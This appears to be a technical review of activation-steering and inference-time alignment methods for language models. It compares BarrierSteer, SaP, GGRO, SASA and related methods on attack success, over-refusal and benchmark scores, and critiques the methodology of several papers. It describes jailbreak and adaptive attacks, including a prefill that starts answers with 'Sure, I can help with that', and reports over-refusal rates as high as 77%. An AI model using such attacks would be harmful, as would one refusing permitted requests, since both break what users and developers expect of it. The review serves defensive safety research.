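Oozeer and colleagues steer tone and debating style with a single classifier that has two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and one output logit per style. Their method, K-Steering, uses gradient descent to minimize the average logit of the styles to avoid minus the average logit of the target styles. The step size starts at α and is multiplied by a decay rate γ < 1 after each step.

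The shrinking steps limit how far the state can move. If the gradient stays the same and γ = 0.9, even an unlimited number of steps moves the state only ten times as far as the first step. The loss doesn't limit this distance, because a logit has no maximum and can keep rising long after the text shows the target style.

In the main tests, the team took one step at one layer in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They compared K-Steering with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds the same vector to every hidden state. That vector is the average state for the target style minus the average for other styles. Each method used the largest push that still produced text GPT-4o-mini rated as coherent. A separate classifier at the model's last layer measured how much the probability of the target styles rose.

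K-Steering raised the classifier's score for the target styles by more than CAA did in 14 of 15 comparisons. With one target style, K-Steering raised the score by 0.17 to 0.56, and CAA by 0.02 to 0.43. With three target styles, K-Steering never raised it by more than 0.09. The classifier that measures the score has the same design as the one that supplies the gradients, so it may make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also had a language model judge the text in 15 cases where the classifier strongly favoured K-Steering. The judge also favoured K-Steering in 10 of these cases, but in only two of the five with three target styles.

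The number of steps mattered most when the steps were large. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, when the first step was small (α up to 1.0), adding more steps improved the results, up to the limit of ten. The best result came from two steps at α = 2.6 or 3.0. At higher α, repeated steps quickly made the text incoherent, and its score fell to zero.

Extra small steps may help partly because they move the state further. A ReLU logit is linear between kinks, so until the state crosses one, several small steps give the same result as one step of the same total length. Over six pairs of styles, the best multi-step settings averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best single steps, applied at every layer, averaged 0.75. CAA, which adds a fixed vector, averaged 0.78 when applied at every layer, so the gradient had no advantage in that test.

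K-Steering also has a variant for removing a style. It reflects the hidden state h across the plane perpendicular to the gradient v of the unwanted logit:

h' = h − 2(h·v / v·v)v

The gradient's length cancels, so the size of the move doesn't depend on how steep the region is. But the formula also doesn't use the score. If h·v is already negative, the reflection makes it positive, which tends to raise the logit that the method is meant to lower. The variant did better than removing a fixed direction for six of ten debating styles, but for none of the six tones.

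### SaP: projection onto a safe region

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, define a safe region and steer only the states outside it. Their method is called SaP, short for Safety Polytope. It passes the hidden state h through a linear layer and a set of ReLUs to get a vector of features f(h), and treats the state as safe if

φₖ·f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k

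Each inequality describes one flat side of the region. Training requires safe examples to satisfy every inequality by a margin and unsafe examples to violate at least one. An entropy term encourages the classifier to use all the sides about equally, according to *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026).

When a state violates any of the inequalities, SaP searches for the nearest state that satisfies them all, then lets the model continue from there. It measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates.

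The sides are flat only in the space of features. In the space of hidden states, they bend at the ReLUs' kinks, and the safe region need not be convex. With one coordinate x and two features, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), the inequality

max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x − 1) ≤ 0.5

holds for x up to 0.5 and again from 1.25 upwards. A search that follows gradients could therefore settle on a safe state that isn't the nearest one.

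The flat sides also reduce accuracy somewhat. Chen and colleagues' polytope classified 91% of test examples correctly for Llama-2-7B, 91% for Ministral-8B and 84% for Qwen2-1.5B. An ordinary neural classifier with the same number of parameters reached 97%, 93% and 88%.

In practice, SaP replaces the exact search with gradient descent on a sum of penalties, one for distance and others for violated inequalities. Tran and colleagues ran 100 steps of size 0.01 and divided the distance penalty by the number of coordinates, which is 1,536 for Qwen2-1.5B, so that penalty pulls each coordinate back by less than 0.001 over the whole search. The hidden state stops moving mainly because the other penalties vanish once it satisfies the inequalities.

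### BarrierSteer: one correction per token

Tran and colleagues' own method, BarrierSteer, replaces the search with a formula. Its barrier functions are four classifiers, each with four hidden layers and GELU activations. If any barrier is negative at the current token, the method combines all four into one smooth function B using log-sum-exp. It then adjusts the hidden state's movement since the previous token by the smallest amount that satisfies the barrier condition, and the remaining layers produce the next token.

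Tran and colleagues call the constant α in the barrier condition the steering strength, but it controls only part of the correction. If B is linear over the distance between two tokens, each correction sets B to its value at the previous token plus α times the size of the current violation. The table gives two examples.

| B at previous token | B at current token | B after correction, α = 0.01 | B after correction, α = 1 |
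|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.103 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.297 | 0 |

A state that has just crossed the boundary returns to the safe side even at α = 0.01, because the correction cancels the whole crossing, but a state that was already unsafe at the previous token hardly moves unless α is large. This may explain why very low strengths worked well against most attacks.

### Results on four models

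The team trained the barriers on answers to 320 harmful requests, each rewritten by nine attack methods. The tests used 80 other requests with the same nine methods, and an adaptive attack that targets the defended model and was not used in training. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model refused. MMLU measures general knowledge, and GSM8K school mathematics. Each cell gives the percentages without and with steering.

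| Model | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 → 0.00 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 → 0.83 | 74 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06 → 1.28 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 → 0.66 | 62 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

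Steering almost eliminated the attacks that resembled the training data and did little harm to three of the models. The adaptive results are more uneven. Gemma's 53% is the lowest figure among the seven strengths tested, and it has a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. The other six strengths gave figures of 64% to 73%, about the same as without steering.

The paper reports a strength of 0.01 for this comparison, but its appendix shows that the Gemma, Ministral and Llama rows come from runs at 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, 61% on Ministral and 19% on Llama. If the team chose the strength for each model after seeing these results, the figures in the table are somewhat optimistic.

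The judge wasn't fully independent either. The same text classifier labelled the training answers and decided whether the final answers were harmful, so any systematic errors would affect both. But it classifies the finished text rather than the hidden state, which rules out the simplest kind of failure, where steering satisfies the barriers without changing the answer.

SaP did much worse in the same tests. It left attack success at 23.9% on Ministral and 5.4% on Qwen, and gave no clear protection against the adaptive attack on any model. Stronger steering didn't help. Attack success on Gemma stayed between 8.0% and 8.5% when Tran and colleagues varied the weight on violated inequalities from 1 to 20. They attribute SaP's poor results to its flat sides. Another possibility is that SaP never flagged the states behind the remaining harmful answers, in which case increasing the weight would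 not have changed those answers.

A simple safety reminder in the prompt cut adaptive attack success on Llama to 2%, almost as low as BarrierSteer's 1.6%. But the reminder raised over-refusal from 42% to 68% and reduced the GSM8K score from 20.9% to 9.6%, so its side effects were far worse than steering's.

### What stronger steering costs

The trade-off is clearest on Qwen2-1.5B, where the team tested strengths from 0.001 to 1.

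| Strength α | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

Raising the steering strength from 0.01 to 1 stopped nearly all adaptive attacks, but the model then refused about three-quarters of harmless prompts. Its MMLU score also fell more than halfway towards the 25% expected from random guessing. The model gave fewer harmful answers partly because it gave fewer useful answers of any kind.

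By contrast, the score on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark had already roughly halved at the lowest strength and barely changed between 0.001 and 0.1. SaP, adding a fixed vector and removing a fixed direction all gave scores between 12.4% and 13.1% on the same model, so the barrier's gradient is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss. Something the barrier shares with these three methods, such as the way the program runs or scores a steered model, seems more likely.

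On Ministral, raising the steering strength from 0.1 to 0.2 increased average over-refusal from 21% to 68% and lowered the GSM8K score from 63% to 10%. A designer would have to test each model to find its safe range of strengths, which may be narrow. Gemma tolerated strong steering much better, with an MMLU score of 65% and over-refusal of 34% at a strength of 1, but steering gave it no protection against the adaptive attack.

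### Whether the local gradient deserves the credit

A linear barrier has the same gradient everywhere, so replacing neural barriers with linear ones is a natural test of whether local gradients help. Tran and colleagues did this with 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, one for each harm category in the WildGuardMix dataset. Without steering, 22.77% of answers to 1,120 new prompts were harmful. Neural barriers reduced this to 0.86%, and linear ones to 2.89%.

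Some of the neural barriers' lead may come from better detection, since a more accurate classifier steers at more of the right moments. The smoothing also complicates the comparison, because the team set the log-sum-exp constant κ to 0.01, which allows an error of up to ln(14)/0.01, or 264. Unless the barriers have values in the hundreds, the merged function is close to the average of all 14 barriers minus 264. Its gradient is then the average of their gradients, and the length of the correction depends mostly on the 264 offset rather than on how unsafe the state is.

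The low figure of 0.86% may therefore reflect very strong steering as much as accurate gradients. With κ = 50, which keeps the error below 0.06, neural barriers left 7.59% of answers harmful. In a separate test on Gemma, oversmoothing by reducing κ from 100 to 1 lowered the MMLU score from 71% to 44% and did not reduce attack success, which was already zero. For WildGuardMix, the team reported only the share of harmful answers, so the effect on harmless prompts is unknown.

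Runs that enforced each of the 14 barriers separately, without smoothing, give a cleaner comparison. Neural barriers left 1.82% of answers harmful, and linear barriers left 8.87%. Better detection could still explain part of the difference.

Another experiment on Gemma used BarrierSteer's classifiers to decide when to steer, but replaced its correction with a fixed intervention. Good timing was clearly not enough to stop the attacks. They succeeded 18.2% of the time when the team added a fixed vector and 12.5% when it removed a fixed direction, compared with 19.5% without steering and zero with BarrierSteer.

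The two ablations don't isolate the effect of the gradient's direction, because BarrierSteer also recalculates the length of the correction at every token. A fixed direction might work much better if the method moved far enough along it each time to satisfy the barrier condition, but Tran and colleagues did not test this. The ablations are good evidence that corrections should depend on the current state, but weaker evidence that the classifier's gradient gives the best local direction.

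The BarrierSteer experiments didn't compare GELU barriers with ReLU ones, so they don't show whether smoothness itself helps. BarrierSteer's lead over SaP, which has ReLU features, doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness either, because SaP also has 30 flat sides instead of four neural barriers and uses a search instead of a formula.

The closest thing to a test of smoothness concerns the strength of steering, not its direction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) scales an existing steering method by a classifier's estimate of how toxic each token is, so steering strengthens gradually instead of switching on at a threshold. Under the same limits on capability loss for all methods, scaling CAA this way cut toxicity from 13.7% to 8.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 4.5% to 3.5% on Gemma-2-2B and from 14.2% to 9.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. With CAST,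 which switches steering fully on or off, toxicity was 11.5%, 14.1% and 11.1% on the same three models.

The team also trained the scaling together with a different steering method, using either a sigmoid or a ReLU to set the steering strength. The ReLU version did better on the two Qwen models, with toxicity of 5.2% on one and 12.9% on the other, compared with 6.1% and 14.8% for the sigmoid. The sigmoid version did better on Gemma, with 0.9% compared with 1.6%. The ReLU's kink affects only the steering strength, and it evidently does no consistent harm there. A kink in the score also changes the gradient's direction, which this experiment doesn't test.

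### Whether the best direction varies

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that no single direction works equally well for every hidden state. If so, a local gradient could improve on a fixed direction. For one behaviour in a small Llama model, they clustered the hidden states and calculated a steering vector for each cluster by averaging the differences between paired examples with and without the behaviour. The clusters' vectors pointed in quite different directions from the overall vector.

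The method probably exaggerates this effect because the team formed the clusters by the positions of the starting states. If the paired states are only loosely related to the starting ones, each cluster's vector will partly point back towards the overall average, even if the behaviour has a single direction.

The steering results are more direct evidence. Curveball Steering maps each hidden state to curved coordinates, applies the same shift there, and maps the result back, so the change to the hidden state differs from one state to another. On multiple-choice questions, it changed the models' answers more than a fixed vector did in seven of eight comparisons. For example, it raised the probability of a power-seeking answer from Llama-3.2-1B by up to 47 percentage points, while the fixed vector raised it by at most 16. In open-ended writing, Curveball Steering did better in only three of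 eight comparisons and worse in four. On the Llama model, a fixed vector raised the judge's rudeness score by 86 points out of 100, while Curveball Steering raised it by 26.

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, get a local direction from the gradient of a smooth score. They store hidden states from examples with the target behaviour (b₁, …, b_m) and without it (a₁, …, a_n), and define

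Π(x) = average of k(x, bⱼ) − average of k(x, aᵢ), with k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)

The gradient of Π points from the state x toward nearby target examples and away from nearby examples of the opposite behaviour. Examples much further than σ from x have almost no influence. If k(x, y) is instead the dot product x·y, the gradient is the same for every x and equals the vector that CAA adds.

Because Π has bounded curvature, Abdullaev and colleagues can prove that a short enough step raises it. For a step of length η, a sufficient condition is

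η < ‖∇Π(x)‖ / (4R²/σ⁴ + 1/σ²)

where all the states lie within a ball of radius R. The gradient of Π is never longer than about 1.2/σ, so if R = σ, the guarantee covers steps of at most about a quarter of σ. In flat regions, it covers only much shorter steps. The team considers the bound too cautious and chooses the step length by testing.

The experiments tested the method on Gemma-2-9B, with a system prompt that discouraged each behaviour. The table shows the average probability, over 50 questions, of the answer that matches the behaviour.

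| Behaviour | No steering | Fixed vector | Curveball Steering | Kernelized Activation Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 27.5% | 40.2% |
| Corrigibility | 0.1% | 33.8% | 35.1% | 43.5% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% | 58.5% |
| Survival instinct | 43.7% | 43.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
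| Sycophancy | 53.2% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.7% |

The kernel method improved on the fixed vector's result by 9 to 11 points for three behaviours and by less than one point for a fourth. None of the methods had a noticeable effect on the last two. Curveball Steering did not clearly beat the fixed vector on any behaviour and did much worse on hallucination, so varying the direction does not automatically improve steering.

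Precision may also matter less than the theory suggests. An approximate version of the kernel method, using only 64 stored states, did better than the exact version for two of the four behaviours that responded to steering and worse for the other two. These experiments support using local directions in general, but they don't test whether the gradient of a trained harm classifier finds them.

### Speed and deployment

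BarrierSteer's formula took 2.4 milliseconds for each token that needed steering. SaP took 191 milliseconds with 100 gradient steps and 140 with a single step. Each extra step added only about half a millisecond, so most of SaP's time must have been fixed overhead that a better implementation might reduce. Generating a full set of answers with Qwen2-1.5B took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

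Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to using BarrierSteer in products. Tran and colleagues say it is "not yet" ready for production, since they tested it only on open models with at most 9 billion parameters. They point out that hidden-state classifiers are already good enough to detect harmful output from leading models. No developer appears to have reported using the gradient of such a classifier to steer a deployed language model.

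## Gradient steering compared with methods that use only the score's value

A safety method can avoid gradients by generating several candidates, scoring them and keeping or favouring the best. This works with any score a program can calculate, including a yes-or-no verdict that jumps at the threshold. However, the method can only choose among candidates the generator already produces.

### Best-of-N selection

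The simplest version, best-of-N, draws N complete answers from a language model and returns the one with the best score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, so higher is better. Only the order of the scores matters. Replacing a logit z with σ(50z), where σ is the sigmoid, leaves the order unchanged, so steep and flat regions do no harm unless rounding makes different scores equal. With a hard pass/fail verdict, all passing candidates tie, and the method can return any of them.

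If the model gives an acceptable answer with probability q, the chance that N samples include at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For N = 64, this is 73% if q is 2%, but only 6% if q is 0.1%. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites this limit as a reason to use gradients.

Drawing more samples also creates more chances for errors in the reward model's scores. On 520 harmful requests to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Yuan and colleagues found that selecting from 32 samples cut harmful answers from 66.0% to 43.7%. Doubling the samples to 64 raised the average reward again, from −8.07 to −7.16, but 43.9% of answers were still harmful.

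Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N eventually gets worse as N grows. They also prove a limit that holds however many samples the method draws. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's own answers. Let C be the average, over an ideal model's answers, of the ideal model's probability divided by the base model's. In the worst case, the true reward falls short of the ideal by at least

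¼√(Cε²)

For example, if the ideal model always gives one answer that the base model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. With ε = 0.02, the shortfall is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using gradients does not obviously remove this limit, which arises because the reward model may be wrong about answers the base model rarely gives. A gradient can lead straight to such answers.

### SEA: following the reward gradient

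Yuan and colleagues' method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), starts from the logits of a complete answer and updates them all together. Each step follows the gradient of the answer's log-probability plus a multiple of its reward, and adds random noise. Choosing the most probable word is not differentiable, so SEA scores the most probable word at each position but calculates the gradient as if the input were a probability-weighted blend of words. The result is the gradient of a smoother function than the one that produced the score.

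In Yuan and colleagues' tests, SEA did better than best-of-64 on safety, truthfulness and reasoning. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, later found the opposite on a safety test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where attacks succeeded 42.2% of the time with SEA and 34.3% with best-of-64. They report that SEA's updates often made the text incoherent, so the base model had to rewrite it. On a 3-billion-parameter model, SEA also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 39.5% to 30.7%.

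The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues mostly used models without instruction tuning, which give good answers less often, so best-of-N has fewer good ones to choose from.

### Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization

Lin and Zhang's method, Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO), uses the gradient only to suggest words:

1. The language model writes its most probable tokens until the entropy of its next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold. High entropy means that the model is unsure how to continue. The text up to that point is one segment.
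2. The program calculates the gradient of the reward with respect to the segment's first token, and uses it to estimate which replacement would raise the reward most.
3. The model rewrites the segment starting with that token. The program repeats this until it has up to eight versions, including the original.
4. The reward model scores every version, and the program keeps the best.

The second step uses the same kind of linear estimate as HotFlip, which can be badly wrong when one word replaces another. Here a wrong estimate wastes a candidate but can't lower the segment's reward, because the original version stays in the pool. The check doesn't protect against errors in the reward model itself.

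The main safety test used harmful prompts with an attack that starts the model's answer with "Sure, I can help with that." A separate guard model, Llama Guard 3, judged the results. CARDS, listed in the table, selects segments by their reward without using gradients.

| Method | Attack success, 8B model | Attack success, 3B model | Harmless prompts refused, 8B | Helpfulness out of 10, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
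| None | 54.0% | 67.8% | 6.0% | 8.03 |
| SEA | 42.2% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 7.34 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 60.5% | 4.4% | 8.41 |
| Best of 64 | 34.3% | 65.9% | 0.4% | 8.67 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 59.4% | 3.6% | 8.75 |

On the 8B model, GGRO beats best-of-64 by eight points, far more than the variation between runs of about one point. On the 3B model, it beats CARDS by only 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The 3B model also had a weaker reward model, so the results don't show whether the smaller model or the weaker reward model reduced the benefit.

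When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and had the language model sample the candidate segments, attack success on the 8B model rose from 26.0% to 38.0%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the gradient helps. Together with SEA's weaker results, it suggests that a reward gradient is more useful for proposing changes than for deciding which ones to keep. Lin and Zhang warn that token-level reward gradients "can be noisy or semantically inconsistent". When they sampled the new token from a gradient-weighted distribution instead of taking the top-ranked token, attack success rose to 29.7%.

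Forcing any unexpected word into the answer might interrupt a harmful reply, whatever the gradient, and the comparison does not rule this out. A test with randomly chosen words would show how much the gradient's direction matters. It would also settle a doubt about the selection formula. As printed, the formula picks the token with the lowest reward gradient, which is the worst choice by the linear estimate. This is probably a misprint, since Lin and Zhang say they aim to raise the reward.

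The results also depend on the entropy threshold. On the first 100 prompts, attack success was 26% at the chosen threshold of 1.5 but 38% at 2.0, where the method inserts fewer words. These prompts are also part of the main test, so the main result may be slightly optimistic. In a later comparison on the same 100 prompts, attack success with GGRO was 22% rather than 26%, so differences of a few points in the smaller tests mean little. This includes the difference between best-of-64 (14%) and GGRO (11%) on another model, Qwen3-8B, where attack success was 25% without any method.

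GGRO was less prone to exploiting the reward model's errors. As best-of-N drew more samples on MMLU-Pro, the reward kept rising but accuracy peaked and then fell. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily up to the limit of eight versions per segment. GGRO was faster on long answers, taking 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions compared with 1,293 for best-of-64. It was slower on short answers, taking 252 minutes compared with 201.

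### SASA: reweighting the next token

Selection can also happen one token at a time. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, fit a linear boundary between the hidden states of toxic and non-toxic text. For each plausible next token, their method, SASA, calculates the margin m, which is the distance from the boundary that the hidden state would have if that token came next. The margin is positive on the non-toxic side. SASA then changes the token's probability p to

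p' ∝ p · exp(βπ), with π = softmax(m)

Here β sets the strength. In one example, the formula lowers the probability of continuing "I wish you" with "die" from 0.03 to 0.003. Ko and colleagues prove that it gives the best trade-off between keeping the average π high and staying close to the model's original probabilities.

They generated 25 short continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score, from 0 to 1, given by Perspective, an outside toxicity classifier. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a larger language model assigns the text a higher probability. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. RAD is an earlier method that reweights tokens using a separate reward model.

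| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 97.4% | 5.28 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.481 | 49.9% | 7.33 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.624 | 68.6% | 6.75 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.20 |

SASA beats RAD at this high strength, but not in every setting. On ordinary prompts, RAD had lower toxicity (0.143 vs. 0.188) and lower perplexity (6.41 vs. 7.01) than SASA at β = 50. SASA worked better on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut average highest toxicity on the provocative prompts from 0.727 to 0.234. It also raised Llama-2's generation time only from 2.9 to 3.1 hours, compared with 5.6 for RAD.

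Ko and colleagues also list results for Plug and Play Language Models, the early gradient method. On ordinary prompts to GPT-2 Large, it produced toxic text for 24.0% of prompts, compared with 19.1% without steering and 0.8% with SASA at full strength. This is only weak evidence against gradient steering, because the 24.0% figure comes from earlier work and Perspective's ratings change over time.

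### Selecting at every denoising step

A diffusion model generates a picture through many small random steps, so a method can select among candidates at each step instead of waiting until the end. The method in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) draws M possible next states at each step, predicts the finished sample from each, and calculates that sample's reward r. It then chooses a state with probability proportional to exp(r/α). The experiments set α to 0, so the method always chooses the state with the highest reward. A second version trains a network to predict the final reward from the unfinished sample.

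Several of the rewards have no usable gradient. A standard program calculates how far an image file compresses, and other programs calculate how drug-like a molecule is or how well it should bind to a protein. The gradient method differentiates the reward of the predicted finished sample, so it needs a differentiable stand-in for these rewards. The table gives median rewards for the version without extra training, where higher is better. Best-of-N had roughly the same computing time.

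| Reward | No guidance | Best-of-N | Gradient guidance | Selection at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image compressibility | −101.4 | −71.2 | −60.1 | −51.1 |
| Image aesthetics | 5.62 | 6.11 | 5.61 | 6.14 |
| Drug-likeness | 0.656 | 0.835 | 0.679 | 0.848 |
| Binding to the protein parp1 | 7.15 | 10.00 | 7.35 | 11.40 |
| Predicted DNA activity | 0.12 | 1.81 | 3.78 | 5.35 |

Selection at every step did best on all five rewards, though its lead over best-of-N was small for aesthetics and drug-likeness. Gradient guidance beat best-of-N on compressibility and DNA activity but barely helped on the other three. The same reward guided the selection and measured its success, so higher scores show effective optimisation but don't necessarily mean better pictures or molecules. Selection at every step compares M candidates each time (20 for images and 10 elsewhere), so it needs about M times the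 usual computing time, or M times the memory if it processes them in parallel.

*Symbolic Music Generation with Non-Differentiable Rule Guided Diffusion* (2024) applies a very similar algorithm, Stochastic Control Guidance, to piano music. One rule sets the note density, which is the number of notes louder than a cutoff. Changing a note's volume slightly almost never changes this count, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Steering with this gradient gave an average error of 2.51, compared with 2.49 without guidance. The table shows other methods' results on the same rule.

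| Method | Candidates per step | Average error | Seconds for four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 2.49 | 25 |
| Gradient of a trained classifier | 1 | 0.70 | 48 |
| Selection | 4 | 0.32 | 278 |
| Selection | 16 | 0.13 | 1,243 |
| Classifier gradient, then selection | 4 | 0.15 | 302 |

With four candidates, adding the classifier's gradient halved the error and took little extra time. It nearly matched selection from 16 candidates in a quarter of the time. As with GGRO, an imperfect gradient produced better candidates, and selection among them used the true score. The rule that sets how often each pitch occurs does have a gradient. For that rule, one gradient method had an error of 0.001, compared with 0.003 for selection from 16 candidates.

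Selection also works poorly when scores are flat. The music experiments start selecting only after the first quarter of the denoising steps, because before then all the candidates have almost the same error and choosing among them would be little better than choosing at random.

Several methods published in 2026 use the candidates' scores to build a direction, instead of keeping one candidate and discarding the rest:

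- *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) weights the directions to neighbouring noise patterns by how much each neighbour improves the reward, much like the value-only gradient estimates used to smooth over jumps.
- *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) generates finished samples first, then pulls the unfinished one towards those with high rewards, using a formula that needs no derivative of a neural network.
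- *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) fits a smooth statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the rewards seen so far and follows its gradient. It scores each new sample with the real reward and refits the model, which gives it a chance to correct a misleading gradient.

### Boundary Guidance: training away from the threshold

A safety filter is least reliable for answers that score near its threshold, and training a generator to avoid being blocked can push its answers into that region. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, train the generator to stay away from the threshold on either side. Unlike the other methods in this section, theirs changes the model's weights and adds no computation when the model runs. The training reward is

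R = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a reward model's rating of the answer and t is the filter's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe. A clearly harmful answer earns as much from the second term as a clearly safe one, because the filter should block it.

This reward has a kink at the threshold, but training uses only the reward's value, not its gradient. The algorithm samples eight answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

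GPT-4.1 rated the harmfulness (0 to 3) and helpfulness (1 to 4) of what users would see after filtering. Harmfulness fell for all four models, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.14 to 0.03 for Qwen2.5-14B. Changes in helpfulness ranged from −0.05 to +0.13. Ball and Haupt compared the trained models only with the originals, so the results don't show that avoiding the threshold works better than training for a lower harm score.

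One variant left u out of the reward. The three larger models still improved, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. Another variant rewarded more clearly harmful answers to harmful prompts, in the hope that the filter would catch them. The filter blocked more answers, up from 33 to 305 for Qwen2.5-14B, but harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because some harmful answers got through. A third variant trained Qwen2.5-7B with a smaller filter, ShieldGemma 2B, which reduced helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10.

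The results also depend on which judge rates the models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the four models trained without u, harmfulness still fell for all of them, but helpfulness fell for all except the largest.

Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method could encourage harmful answers that the filter confidently classifies as safe. If t is 0.01 for such an answer, the second term is 0.49, almost its maximum. This risk is more serious with guard models that score most texts near 0 or 1, which also make the second term nearly constant.

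### Value, order or slope

The methods differ in which features of the score they depend on.

| Method | What it needs from the score |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Order of the complete answers |
| Selection at every denoising step, α = 0 | Order of the predicted finished samples |
| SASA | Value of the margin for each candidate token |
| Boundary Guidance | Value, measured from the threshold |
| GGRO | Order of the slopes for different tokens, then order of the segments |
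| SEA | Slope, including its size |
| BarrierSteer (hidden-state steering) | Value and slope, including its size |

Replacing a score x with σ(50x) would affect these methods differently. Best-of-N and GGRO would make the same choices as before, apart from rounding. GGRO's choices would stay the same because the change multiplies all the slopes at a given point by the same positive number. SEA adds the reward's gradient to the language model's own, so the reward would contribute almost nothing in the flat regions. Boundary Guidance would give little incentive to move an answer beyond x = 0.1 or −0.1, where the second term of its reward is already 0.493 out of a possible 0.5.

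Hidden-state steering could also use its gradient to propose a correction. A system could write an answer with and without the correction, score both finished texts, and keep the safer one. This would roughly double the compute needed for generation, and the scorer would have to be independent of the steering classifier to catch its mistakes.
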